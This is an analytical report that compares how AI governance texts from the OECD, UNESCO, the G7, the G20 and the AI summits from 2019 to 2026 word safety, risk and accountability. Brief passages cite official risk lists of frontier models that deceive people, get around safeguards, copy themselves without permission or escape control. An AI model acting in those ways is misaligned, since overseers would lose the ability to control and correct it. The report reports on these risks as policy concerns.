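The G20 annex therefore lacks the OECD's newer wording on overriding unsafe systems, human oversight and misinformation, and still lists risk management under safety. It also lacks the OECD's request that governments cooperate on "interoperable" governance. The Chapel Hill ministers instead called on members to "preserve national sovereignty".

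The 2019 wording is firmer than the 2024 revision about giving people plain information to challenge an AI system's decision. If a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, the bank should, under the 2019 wording, give the applicant plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision as a basis for challenging it. In 2024 the OECD extended plain information to everyone a system affects and added the sources of data, but only "where feasible and useful". The refused applicant should still get information that makes a challenge possible, but it need not always be plain. Both versions let the bank adapt what it provides to the context.

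Leaving out the definitions also had a small advantage. The OECD had to rewrite its definition of an AI system in 2023, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. The G20 didn't have to make a similar change because its annex never defined the term.

When the OECD revised its principles, six G20 countries had not adhered to the Recommendation and had accepted only the 2019 wording. Saudi Arabia has since accepted the new version by becoming an adherent. India is one of the other five, so a fair test of whether it follows the principles it endorsed through the G20 should use the 2019 clauses. A test of Japan, which is an adherent, can use the OECD's current ones.

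## How did the OECD, UNESCO and the Hiroshima process word safety?

The OECD changed its main safety clause only slightly between 2019 and 2024. UNESCO and the G7 differ from the OECD by much more than that, both in how safe they want AI systems to be and in whom they ask to make them safe. The table applies the five-part test to the main safety clause in each text.

| Part | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 | G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 |
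|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Nobody in the clause; AI actors in the text as a whole | Same | Nobody in the clause; mainly states in the text as a whole | Organisations developing the most advanced AI systems |
| Operative verb | "should" | "should" | "should" | "should", softened by "seek to ensure" |
| Object | Systems that pose no "unreasonable safety risk" | Systems that pose no unreasonable "safety and/or security risks" | Removal of all "unwanted harms" and vulnerabilities to attack | Testing and mitigation, so that systems pose no "unreasonable risks" |
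| Qualifiers | Covers misuse if it is "foreseeable" | Same | None | "appropriate measures"; "commensurate to the risks" |
| Follow-up clause | Committee report on the whole text | Same | Chapter on monitoring for the whole text | A promise to develop monitoring tools |

### What counts as an unreasonable risk?

In both versions of principle 1.4, the OECD describes the result an AI system should achieve, which is to "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable risk, whether in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

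The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain. Governments allow cars on the road, for example, even though a car with good brakes can still kill somebody. The OECD doesn't set the threshold. Its explanatory page *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* says that laws in areas such as consumer protection already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must determine how far those laws apply to AI. Two adherents could therefore both follow the principle and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

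The threshold for an unreasonable safety risk is easiest to find where a government already regulates the product. In its report on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) cited laws on self-driving cars in six countries, including Germany and Japan, as examples of preventing such risks. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison is harder to judge, because legislators wrote consumer law mostly with physical products in mind.

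The word "foreseeable" makes the standard stricter because a company can't dismiss a risk by saying it never intended the use. A company that releases a chatbot, for example, can foresee that some users will ask it for malware. The standard also becomes stricter over time without any change in wording, because once researchers publish a new way around a model's safeguards, other developers can foresee that somebody will try it. The clause probably doesn't cover misuse that nobody could have anticipated, unless this counts as one of the "other adverse conditions". In 2024 the OECD partly filled that gap in its human rights principle, which asked AI actors for safeguards against intentional and unintentional misuse and didn't mention foreseeability.

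The change from "safety risk" to "safety and/or security risks" strengthened the safety clause only slightly, because the OECD had already asked for systems to be "secure". If a hiring system leaks applicants' files, for example, nobody is in physical danger, so the leak might not have been a "safety risk" under the 2019 wording, but it is clearly a security risk. The OECD's five-year report doesn't mention this change in its conclusions on the principle, so the drafters may only have been tidying the wording.

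### Information integrity as a safety issue

In 2024, the OECD added clauses on overriding harmful systems and on information integrity to its safety principle. The second calls for mechanisms, "where technically feasible", to "bolster information integrity while ensuring respect for freedom of expression". The OECD worried that generative AI would spread false content and make it harder for people to find accurate, evidence-based information from a range of sources.

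This new commitment strengthened the principle slightly. "Where technically feasible" is a stricter qualifier than "as appropriate", since a company can't call a mechanism technically infeasible just because it is expensive. But the clause doesn't specify who must act, and "bolster" sets no minimum. A company that put a small label on some of its AI-generated images could claim to have complied.

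The OECD's safety principle no longer names who is responsible for carrying it out. In 2019 only its clauses on traceability and risk management named AI actors, and those clauses are now under accountability. AI actors are still responsible for safety, because the OECD calls on them elsewhere in the text to implement all five principles, but this is no longer clear when the safety principle is quoted alone. The OECD's explanatory page doesn't reflect the move and still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep systems safe.

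The move also affects anyone who counts rules by principle. Tommaso Giardini and Johannes Fritz match 74 kinds of regulatory requirement to the OECD principles. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reported that the share under safety fell by 7 percent once they had adapted their matching to the new text. By this measure, countries appeared to be regulating safety less after a revision that the OECD described as having an "enhanced focus on safety".

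### UNESCO's stricter standard

Under UNESCO's safety principle, "unwanted harms" and vulnerabilities to attack should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated" throughout a system's life cycle, with no threshold of reasonableness. Nobody can fully meet that standard, since even a well-tested medical system will sometimes miss a tumour. The wording is more demanding than the OECD's but less useful for deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to release. The principle mentions only one means of achieving safety, better access to good training data with protection for privacy. In a later chapter on policy, UNESCO asks AI actors to test systems broadly before release if they might endanger human rights.

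UNESCO's more distinctive contribution is its principle of proportionality and doing no harm. It first addresses whether AI should be used for a purpose at all, while the OECD addresses whether a system is safe to use. The AI method must suit a legitimate aim, must not violate human rights, and should have "rigorous scientific foundations". No process in the system's life cycle "shall exceed what is necessary" for that aim.

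A school's face recognition system for taking attendance would probably satisfy the OECD's safety principle if it were accurate and secure. It would have trouble satisfying UNESCO's proportionality principle, because a teacher can call out names instead. Software that supposedly detects criminal intent from a person's face would fail UNESCO's principle on scientific grounds, however reliably it ran.

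If any harm is possible, even if it is neither serious nor likely, UNESCO's Recommendation calls for a risk assessment and measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". States apply the whole Recommendation voluntarily, however, so the "shall" in its proportionality principle has less force than it would in a treaty.

UNESCO addresses its Recommendation to states, both as regulators and as users of AI, and offers guidance to everyone else. It asks governments and international organisations to take "a leading role" on safety by developing international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". These would add the precision that UNESCO's own safety principle lacks. UNESCO also asks public authorities to assess their existing and planned AI systems and prohibit those that would violate the state's human rights obligations.

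### The ban on social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO ends its paragraph on proportionality with a prohibition: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring usually means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The prohibition is unusual in these texts because it has no qualifier such as "where feasible" or "as appropriate".

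UNESCO's ban on social scoring and mass surveillance is still easy to evade, because the principle doesn't define either practice or specify who the ban applies to. A government that scans every face in a railway station could argue that it is looking for a few suspects, and that this isn't mass surveillance. The official text uses "or", so it bans each practice on its own, but IPS quoted it as "social scoring and mass surveillance", which somebody could read as prohibiting only systems that do both.

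China, as a UNESCO member, adopted the ban in 2021, but the United States did not, because it wasn't a member at the time. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) records that the United States attended that year's negotiations as an observer, alongside 102 member states.

Neither the revised OECD Recommendation nor any of the Hiroshima documents repeats the ban. The OECD asks AI actors to respect privacy and non-discrimination but doesn't rule out any particular use. The G7 came closer in the Hiroshima code, which says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "undermine democratic values" or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". A mass surveillance system could well fit that description. But the G7 left each organisation to judge whether its own system does, and the code wouldn't cover the many surveillance systems that don't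 need the most advanced AI.

Six of the G7's seven countries had adopted UNESCO's ban two years earlier. The G7 may have left it out of the Hiroshima process because of the United States, or because its members were thinking about chatbots and image generators. Later statements from Rio and Paris referred to UNESCO's work only in general terms, which is much weaker than repeating the ban. The ban still applies to UNESCO's members, but it has not spread.

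### What the G7 asks developers to do

The Hiroshima code uses almost the same threshold as the OECD, "unreasonable risks", but mostly prescribes steps for developers to take rather than an outcome to achieve. Developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before they release a system and while it is in use. They should combine their own tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They should test in secure environments and at several points in the lifecycle, particularly before release. After release, they should monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse.

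An outsider can check some of what the G7 asks more easily than the OECD's clause, for example by finding out whether a company hired external testers. But good procedures don't guarantee a safe product. A company that tests carefully, tries to fix what it finds and still releases an unreasonably risky model has failed the OECD's standard. Unless the remaining risks are "substantial", it has arguably done what the G7 asked, because its measures only had to "seek to ensure" safety.

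The code also lists seven kinds of risk for developers to consider when designing tests. The G7 almost certainly adapted the list from promises that seven AI companies made to the US government in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out those promises, describes some of the risks in nearly identical words.

| Risk | Company promises, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
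|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and mentions non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Same |
| Physical systems | Controlling them | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models copying themselves | Adds models training other models |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Adds breaches of law, such as privacy law |
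| Democracy | Not listed | Disinformation and threats to human rights |
| Chain reactions | Not listed | One event that harms up to a whole city, field of activity or community |
| Attention required | "significant attention" | "attention", "as appropriate" |

The G7 therefore broadened what the wording covered while making the request less strict. "As appropriate" makes sense for the developer of an image generator, who has little need to test for nuclear risks. But the developer of a general-purpose model can use the same phrase to justify skipping an expensive test, and the code gives nobody else the authority to overrule that decision.

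The verb "commit" is also misleading in the G7 code, which says that "organizations commit" to consider the seven risks, although companies had not agreed to the code. The G7 kept the verb from the White House's list, where it was accurate because the companies had made the promises themselves. In the G7 code, it is accurate only for an organisation that later endorses the code.

The political scientist Jelena Cupać argues in *The Gender Code* (2025) that risk-based frameworks tend to focus on separate, measurable harms and can miss broader patterns of discrimination. She also notes that neither the Hiroshima principles nor the accompanying code of conduct mentions gender, whereas UNESCO devotes a whole policy area to it. The G7 did list societal risks, but a developer tests one system at a time. If ten companies' hiring tools each favour men slightly, every tool might pass its own test while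 women find it much harder to get a job.

### Edits between the draft and the final text

Comparing the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, from October 2023, with the final principles shows what the drafters changed in the last weeks. The most important safety edit was probably to the eleventh principle, on training data. In the draft, the G7 asked developers to commit to safeguards on data that "could result in harmful model capabilities", which could include detailed instructions for growing dangerous viruses. In the final principles, developers are only "encouraged" to manage data quality, and the stated purpose is to reduce harmful bias. The drafters did not move the original request to another principle.

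Several other edits gave developers more room:

- The draft was for developers and users of "advanced AI systems". The final principles are for those of "the most advanced AI systems".
- The drafters added "where technically feasible" to the request for watermarks and similar ways of identifying AI-generated content. The OECD used the same qualifier six months later in its information integrity clause.
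- They added "where feasible" to the request for processes to evaluate and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle.
- They removed "violate human rights" from the description of unacceptable systems, though "substantial risks" to human rights remained.

Not every change went in that direction. For example, the final text adds evaluation reports to the information that developers should share. Some differences between the principles and the code, which were issued on the same day, look like accidents rather than an attempt to weaken the code, because they change its strength in opposite directions. Under the principles, organisations should not develop systems in a way that would "enable criminal misuse", while the code uses "promote". The code's version is much weaker, because a chatbot that writes convincing scam emails enables crime without promoting it. But the code is firmer about governments'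 human rights obligations, which are to "ensure" full respect for those rights rather than to "promote" it, as in the principles.

### From all AI actors to developers

In September 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed work on principles "applicable for all AI actors" and a separate code for developers, according to a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But when the principles were published on 30 October, their title referred only to organisations developing advanced AI. One sentence in the principles still applied them to all AI actors "when and as applicable", but that sentence does not appear in the code.

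On 1 December the G7 ministers filled the gap with a third document, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It repeats the headings of the eleven principles for developers and applies them to everyone "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms". It encourages all AI actors to "read and understand" the principles for developers, and adds a twelfth principle that they should improve digital literacy and share information about emerging risks. A hospital that uses an advanced diagnostic model could come close to complying by reading the document and training its staff.

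The Hiroshima texts made the safety commitment more specific for developers of leading models. The OECD had asked for safe systems, and the G7 specified which tests to run, when to run them and which dangers to look for. The G7 added little for other AI actors, but it didn't release them from any commitment, since all seven countries still adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

UNESCO had asked states to lead on safety. The G7 reminded states that they "must" respect human rights law, but asked organisations developing AI to do the safety work "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Compared with UNESCO's text, this shifted the work from states to developers, at least until governments produced those rules.

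The scope also changes over time. "The most advanced" has no definition, and a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 no longer is, though it can still do the same damage. The White House's list used a fixed baseline instead. It covered generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others released by July 2023, so a model that passed this threshold stayed in scope even after better ones were released. The disadvantage was that the list excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2.

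Support for the Hiroshima process has since spread well beyond the G7. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the research and advocacy group CAIDP, reports 66 countries in the Friends Group of supporting governments as of March 2026. Few of them have a developer of the most advanced systems, so most can support the code without any domestic organisation having to change its practices.

### From "trustworthy" to "safe, secure, and trustworthy"

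The OECD uses "trustworthy" for AI that follows all five of its principles, only one of which includes safety. UNESCO likewise treats trustworthiness as the result of applying its principles. In either sense, a trustworthy system is already safe and secure, so the first two words of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" are redundant.

The White House used the words differently in July 2023. It put pre-release testing under "safety", and protection against hackers and insiders under "security". "Trust" covered most of what remained, including labels for AI-generated content, bias, privacy and the protection of children. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" that September. The US government had also promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. In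 October the G7 opened both its principles and its code with the aim of promoting "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI worldwide". The phrase probably came from the US government, since the G7 also reused much of the US risk list.

The G7 didn't adopt the American meaning consistently. The draft principles asked for testing to ensure "robustness, safety and security", but the final version replaced "robustness", which engineers can test, with "trustworthiness", which is much broader. In a statement that December, the G7 leaders described "trustworthy AI" as a shared vision and "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" as the overall objective, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The OECD kept "trustworthy" on its own when it revised its principles in 2024.

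The longer phrase made safety more prominent, but it also let drafters remove safety by deleting a word, as the G20 ministers did at Chapel Hill. The ministers could have replied to critics that "trustworthy" includes safety, which is true in the OECD's sense of the word but not in the White House's. In the White House's usage, the deleted word stood for testing AI systems before release.

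## How did summit and G7 declarations on safety change from 2023 to 2026?

The wording on safety became more precise between the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and the Seoul summit in May 2024, and then most of it disappeared. G7 leaders left "safety" out of their 2025 statement on AI, and the declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Later in 2026, governments started using "safety" again, first about children and then about advanced AI in general.

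### Bletchley: a strong warning and modest promises

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, governments wrote that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", meaning that a model does something its developers and users never wanted. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

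No later summit text describes the danger as starkly, but the accompanying promises were mild. The governments used the verb "resolve" four times, including in pledges to work together, support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety, and keep up an international dialogue. No government promised to test a model, pass a law or stop a release. In their main pledge on frontier AI, they resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". "As appropriate" applies only to "act", so a government could study the risks for years without acting and still keep the pledge.

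The governments put much of the responsibility on companies, saying that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of unusually powerful systems, through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". The sentence describes this responsibility without using "should" and leaves developers to work out what it requires.

The Bletchley Declaration defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the threshold is fixed and more models meet it every year, which makes the definition broader than it looks. The threshold in the Hiroshima code, by contrast, keeps rising.

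### Seoul: which risks are severe?

Six months later, the ministers who met in Seoul wrote "severe" instead of "catastrophic", but they explained the risks they feared much more clearly. In the copy published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight by deceiving people, circumventing its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, although the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned cybersecurity. The list may not have been meant to be complete.

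The ministers also gave governments a larger role. They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models, and an increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their own countries. "Recognise" is a weak verb, but a government that has described this work as its own will find it harder to argue later that industry should do it alone.

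However, the ministers at Seoul weakened the clause on developers that they were "reaffirming" from Bletchley. They changed "particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety" of frontier systems to "the particular responsibility of developers for the safety of these systems", and dropped the examples of what developers should do. The leaders' *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) extended the responsibility to organisations that deploy frontier AI. Together, the Seoul texts set slightly weaker expectations for developers than Bletchley had, and stronger ones for governments and deployers.

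The most ambitious part of the ministerial statement was about thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them. The ministers wrote that they "plan" to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit in France. The British government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* used stronger wording, describing countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers didn't call the thresholds shared, and they aimed to develop proposals, not to agree on limits, before the next summit.

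The leaders presented safety as one of three "inter-related goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity. They supported the creation of AI safety institutes, public or government-backed bodies for testing and research, and hoped to link them in an international network. The leaders added two goals but kept a practical programme for safety, so they don't appear to have retreated from it.

### What the companies promised

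On the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which is more demanding than anything the governments signed.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In it, the company would set thresholds at which severe risks become "intolerable", explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risks below the thresholds. The word "commit" is accurate for these undertakings, but not for the Hiroshima code.

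Suppose a company decides that a model is intolerable if it gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model does this. The company can add filters, test again and release the model if it judges the remaining risk below the threshold. It has to stop only if no safeguard works. The company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them can overrule it.

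Two provisions limit this freedom. The commitments say "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so an outsider may be able to tell when a company's threshold is too vague. A company that changes its approach must also explain why in a public update. It can still raise an inconvenient threshold, but doing so quietly would break the commitments. However, companies can withhold details that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm.

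Of the companies' promises, publishing a framework was the easiest to check, and for some companies it required little new work. OpenAI's Anna Makanju pointed out in the British press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that OpenAI had adopted its own framework the year before. The British government's page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, but the added signatures don't show that anybody complied. Paris was the obvious occasion for governments to list who had met the deadline, but their statement there only "note[s] the voluntary commitments".

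The promise to stop is much harder to check than the promise to publish. A company may shelve a dangerous model without announcing it, and a company that should have shelved one can say its safeguards were sufficient. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the same press release but added that they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

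### Paris: safety without thresholds

Safety appears in the Paris statement mostly as one adjective in a list. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, "safe" appears twice, as the fourth of six adjectives and then the fifth of seven, between "ethical" and "secure". The statement also includes a short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories said that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity".

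Information integrity is the only risk the statement mentions. A promise about it has more to do with content moderation, which the technology industry also calls "trust and safety", than with biological weapons.

The omissions from the Paris statement are more telling than its adjectives. The signatories didn't mention severe risks, frontier AI or thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had aimed to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit. They also left out the safety institutes and the scientific report that the ministers had looked forward to, but they reaffirmed plans for a separate scientific panel at the United Nations. Because an earlier summit had given the French hosts the task of addressing thresholds, that omission counts as a weakening and not just a change of theme.

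Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also includes a note limiting its scope to "civil applications and use of AI only". The drafters presented this as the approach of the earlier summits too.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement, Business Standard reported. The United Kingdom had hosted the Bletchley summit, and the United States is home to most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The refusal doesn't show what either government thought of the safety paragraph, since they may have objected to other clauses. But it means that even the paragraph's mild promises didn't cover the United States.

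### New Delhi: "potential security aspects"

The New Delhi declaration has a section called "Secure and Trusted AI", which takes up about 100 of its 890 words. Participants called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and economic benefits. They also recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

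One phrase in this section closely resembles the Bletchley text:

| Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|
| "deepening our understanding of" | "deepening our understanding of" |
| "these potential risks" | "the potential security aspects" |
| "and of actions to address them" | No equivalent |
| "is especially urgent" | "remains important" |

The word "remains" suggests that the drafters had an earlier text in mind, though the phrase is common enough in diplomatic writing for this to be a coincidence. If they did, every change made the sentence weaker. The later text uses "aspect", which can refer to anything, where the earlier one uses "risks", which are bad by definition. It also keeps the need for governments to understand the problem but drops the need to understand what to do about it.

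The change from safety to security also narrowed the subject. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while safety means protecting people from harm by the system. If a model works as designed but gives a user bad medical advice, that probably isn't a security failure. The New Delhi declaration's words "secure" and "robust" match two of the three terms in the OECD's heading "robustness, security and safety", but leave out "safety". The OECD's use of "trustworthy" includes safety, but the declaration doesn't refer to the OECD.

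A change of signatories can't explain much of this. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye are on the list of 2026 signatories published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Those governments had agreed to the word "catastrophic" in 2023. In 2026 they chose not to repeat any of the Bletchley text, but they didn't withdraw it, and they described their new work as complementing existing initiatives, so the text still stands and can be quoted.

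The section includes the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that collects tools, benchmarks and good practices. A country with no testing institute might find this more useful than a threshold it cannot measure. However, participants only recognised the platform's development, and no government promised to fund or use it.

### The G7 leaders at Kananaskis and Evian

The G7 opened its 2023 code with the aim of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the G7 (2025) issued a statement on "AI for prosperity" that instead called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". The word "safe" appears only in the title of an earlier action plan that the statement cites. The leaders committed to speed up the use of AI in government, help small firms adopt it and deal with its energy demand. The only risks they mentioned were "the risks of disruption and exclusion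 from today's technological revolution", which developing countries had raised.

A year later, under France's presidency, the G7 returned to frontier models. On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) acknowledged that criminals and other malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks and to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities". This list resembles the Seoul ministers' list, but it adds cyberattacks and omits models that escape human control. The ministers put these risks under the heading "Promoting Secure AI" and promised a "pro-innovation approach". They used the word "safety" only in a separate section on protecting minors.

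The G7 leaders met at Evian in mid-June 2026 and issued nine joint statements, none of them devoted to AI in general. The main passage on AI is three sentences in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). Because of the "rapid advancement" of frontier models, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" opportunities and potential risks, and asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The return of "frontier" matters because the word was missing from the Paris, Kananaskis and New Delhi texts. The leaders were also unusually clear about whom they were asking, but they asked mainly for discussion and set no deadline.

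The leaders' discussions went well beyond their written commitments. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended a session with them. Days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported talks on a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), Macron, who hosted the summit, argued for better regulation of frontier models and announced plans for a platform on which democracies would set common standards. The platform would be a much stronger commitment than the written one, but this is Macron's account of a conversation.

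The Evian leaders used far firmer language about children. In their call on minors, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they wrote that it is important for providers of conversational AI to apply safety settings by default. They also wrote that digital services "must" detect and remove child sexual abuse material, and they told their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The G7 could still agree on the word "safety", mandatory wording and a deadline for reviewing progress when the subject was less divisive than frontier AI.

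The official text of this call says the purpose of the evaluations is to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reported that leaders had agreed to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which is easy to misread as a promise to test frontier models.

G7 discussions linked advanced AI and safety again in autumn 2026. In September, BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed such an organization with other governments. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair issued a statement on frontier AI. A Japanese news report, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), said that setting up an expert high-level group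 was one option. The agenda item was "AI security", though the report's headline uses 安全, which usually means "safety".

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, has both "safety" and "security" in its title. It opens with a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". This shared responsibility is still vaguer than the Seoul ministers' "our role to establish frameworks", but the declaration again lists safety first, ahead of access.

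### Counting the words

The table shows how often seven terms appear in each text, with the rate per thousand words in brackets. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", while "security" excludes "cybersecurity". The counts exclude titles, section headings, lists of signatories and the annex to the Kananaskis statement. Text lengths are approximate.

| Text | Words | Safety | Risk | Security | Accountability | Oversight | Human rights | Voluntary |
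|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (0.9) | 3 (2.6) | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 680 | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.5) | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 1,770 | 20 (11.3) | 22 (12.4) | 6 (3.4) | 2 (1.1) | 3 (1.7) | 2 (1.1) | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 790 | 4 (5.1) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | 1,020 | 0 | 1 (1.0) | 3 (2.9) | 1 (1.0) | 0 | 1 (1.0) | 1 (1.0) |
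| New Delhi, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (11.2) |

The use of "safety" fell too much for differences in text length to explain. The rate was 11 or 12 per thousand words in both Seoul texts, halved in Paris and then fell to zero. Meanwhile, "voluntary" rose from zero to about the rate that "safety" had in Seoul. The earlier texts were no more binding, but their drafters didn't stress this.

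The smaller counts are less reliable. The only use of "security" in the Bletchley text refers to food security. The three uses in the Kananaskis text refer to national, job and energy security, not to protecting AI systems. The six in the Seoul ministers' statement include a mention of the UN Security Council, and one of the statement's twenty uses of "safety" is in "social safety nets". The counts of "safety" also leave out "safe", which appears three times in the Bletchley text, twice in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text.

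Evian is not in the table because its passage on AI is only 106 words long, too short to give a meaningful rate. Its single use of "risks" would count as more than nine per thousand words, well above the rate for the Seoul leaders' declaration.

### Retreat, correction or compromise?

The counts, the missing thresholds and the New Delhi sentence about "security aspects" all suggest that governments retreated from safety. Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public. The main objection to reading the texts as a retreat is that a government can stop writing about safety while its institute goes on testing models. The New Delhi declaration contained no call to end that testing.

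A more favourable reading is that the later summits corrected a bias. Bletchley's agenda suited countries that have frontier AI developers or expect to be among the first harmed by frontier models. About 60 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration had not been at Bletchley, and many of them need computing power, skills and affordable access more urgently than thresholds for models they are unlikely to build. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, described New Delhi as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. The word "theoretical" looked wrong four months later, when the US government was suspending models on security grounds. But the complaint that the first summits neglected poorer countries is reasonable, since the Bletchley declaration offered them little more than a sentence about the digital divide and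 capacity building.

Reading the change as a correction works better for development than for rights. The phrase "human rights" has its highest rate in the Paris statement and doesn't appear in the New Delhi declaration. Even on development, the New Delhi participants promised little. They "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses, a network of scientific institutions, a platform for social empowerment, principles for retraining workers and a playbook on infrastructure. As the G20 showed in 2019, governments can take note of something without committing to it. If poorer countries gave up safety commitments in exchange for help with development, they didn't get much help.

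The New Delhi text can also be read as a compromise to widen the coalition. The United States and the United Kingdom signed after refusing to do so in Paris, and Russia and Iran joined a summit declaration for the first time. A text that all of them can accept is bound to have little substance, but having them in the same process may be useful later.

The breadth of participation can't fully explain the change in wording. China and the United States both accepted the Bletchley warning in 2023, so their rivalry didn't make strong wording impossible then. The Kananaskis statement left out "safety" even though it needed the agreement of only seven countries and the European Union, all close partners that had endorsed "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" less than two years earlier.

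## Who is accountable, for what and to whom, in each text?

Of the main texts, only UNESCO's Recommendation says that a person harmed by an AI decision should have somebody to complain to. In 2024 the OECD lengthened the list of risks that AI actors should manage and loosened the clause that helps people challenge a decision. It still doesn't specify whom AI actors answer to. The G7 mostly asks developers to publish information about themselves. Governments expect even less of themselves, since after 2029 the OECD's committee has to report on what they have done only once every ten years.

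### What moved into the accountability principle

In 2019 the OECD's accountability principle (1.5) was a single sentence that made AI actors accountable according to their roles, the context and the state of the art. In 2024 the OECD kept this sentence and added two clauses, taking much of their wording from the safety principle.

| Topic | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accountability | Principle 1.5 | Principle 1.5 | None |
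| Traceability | Under safety | Under accountability | Moved; serves a wider purpose |
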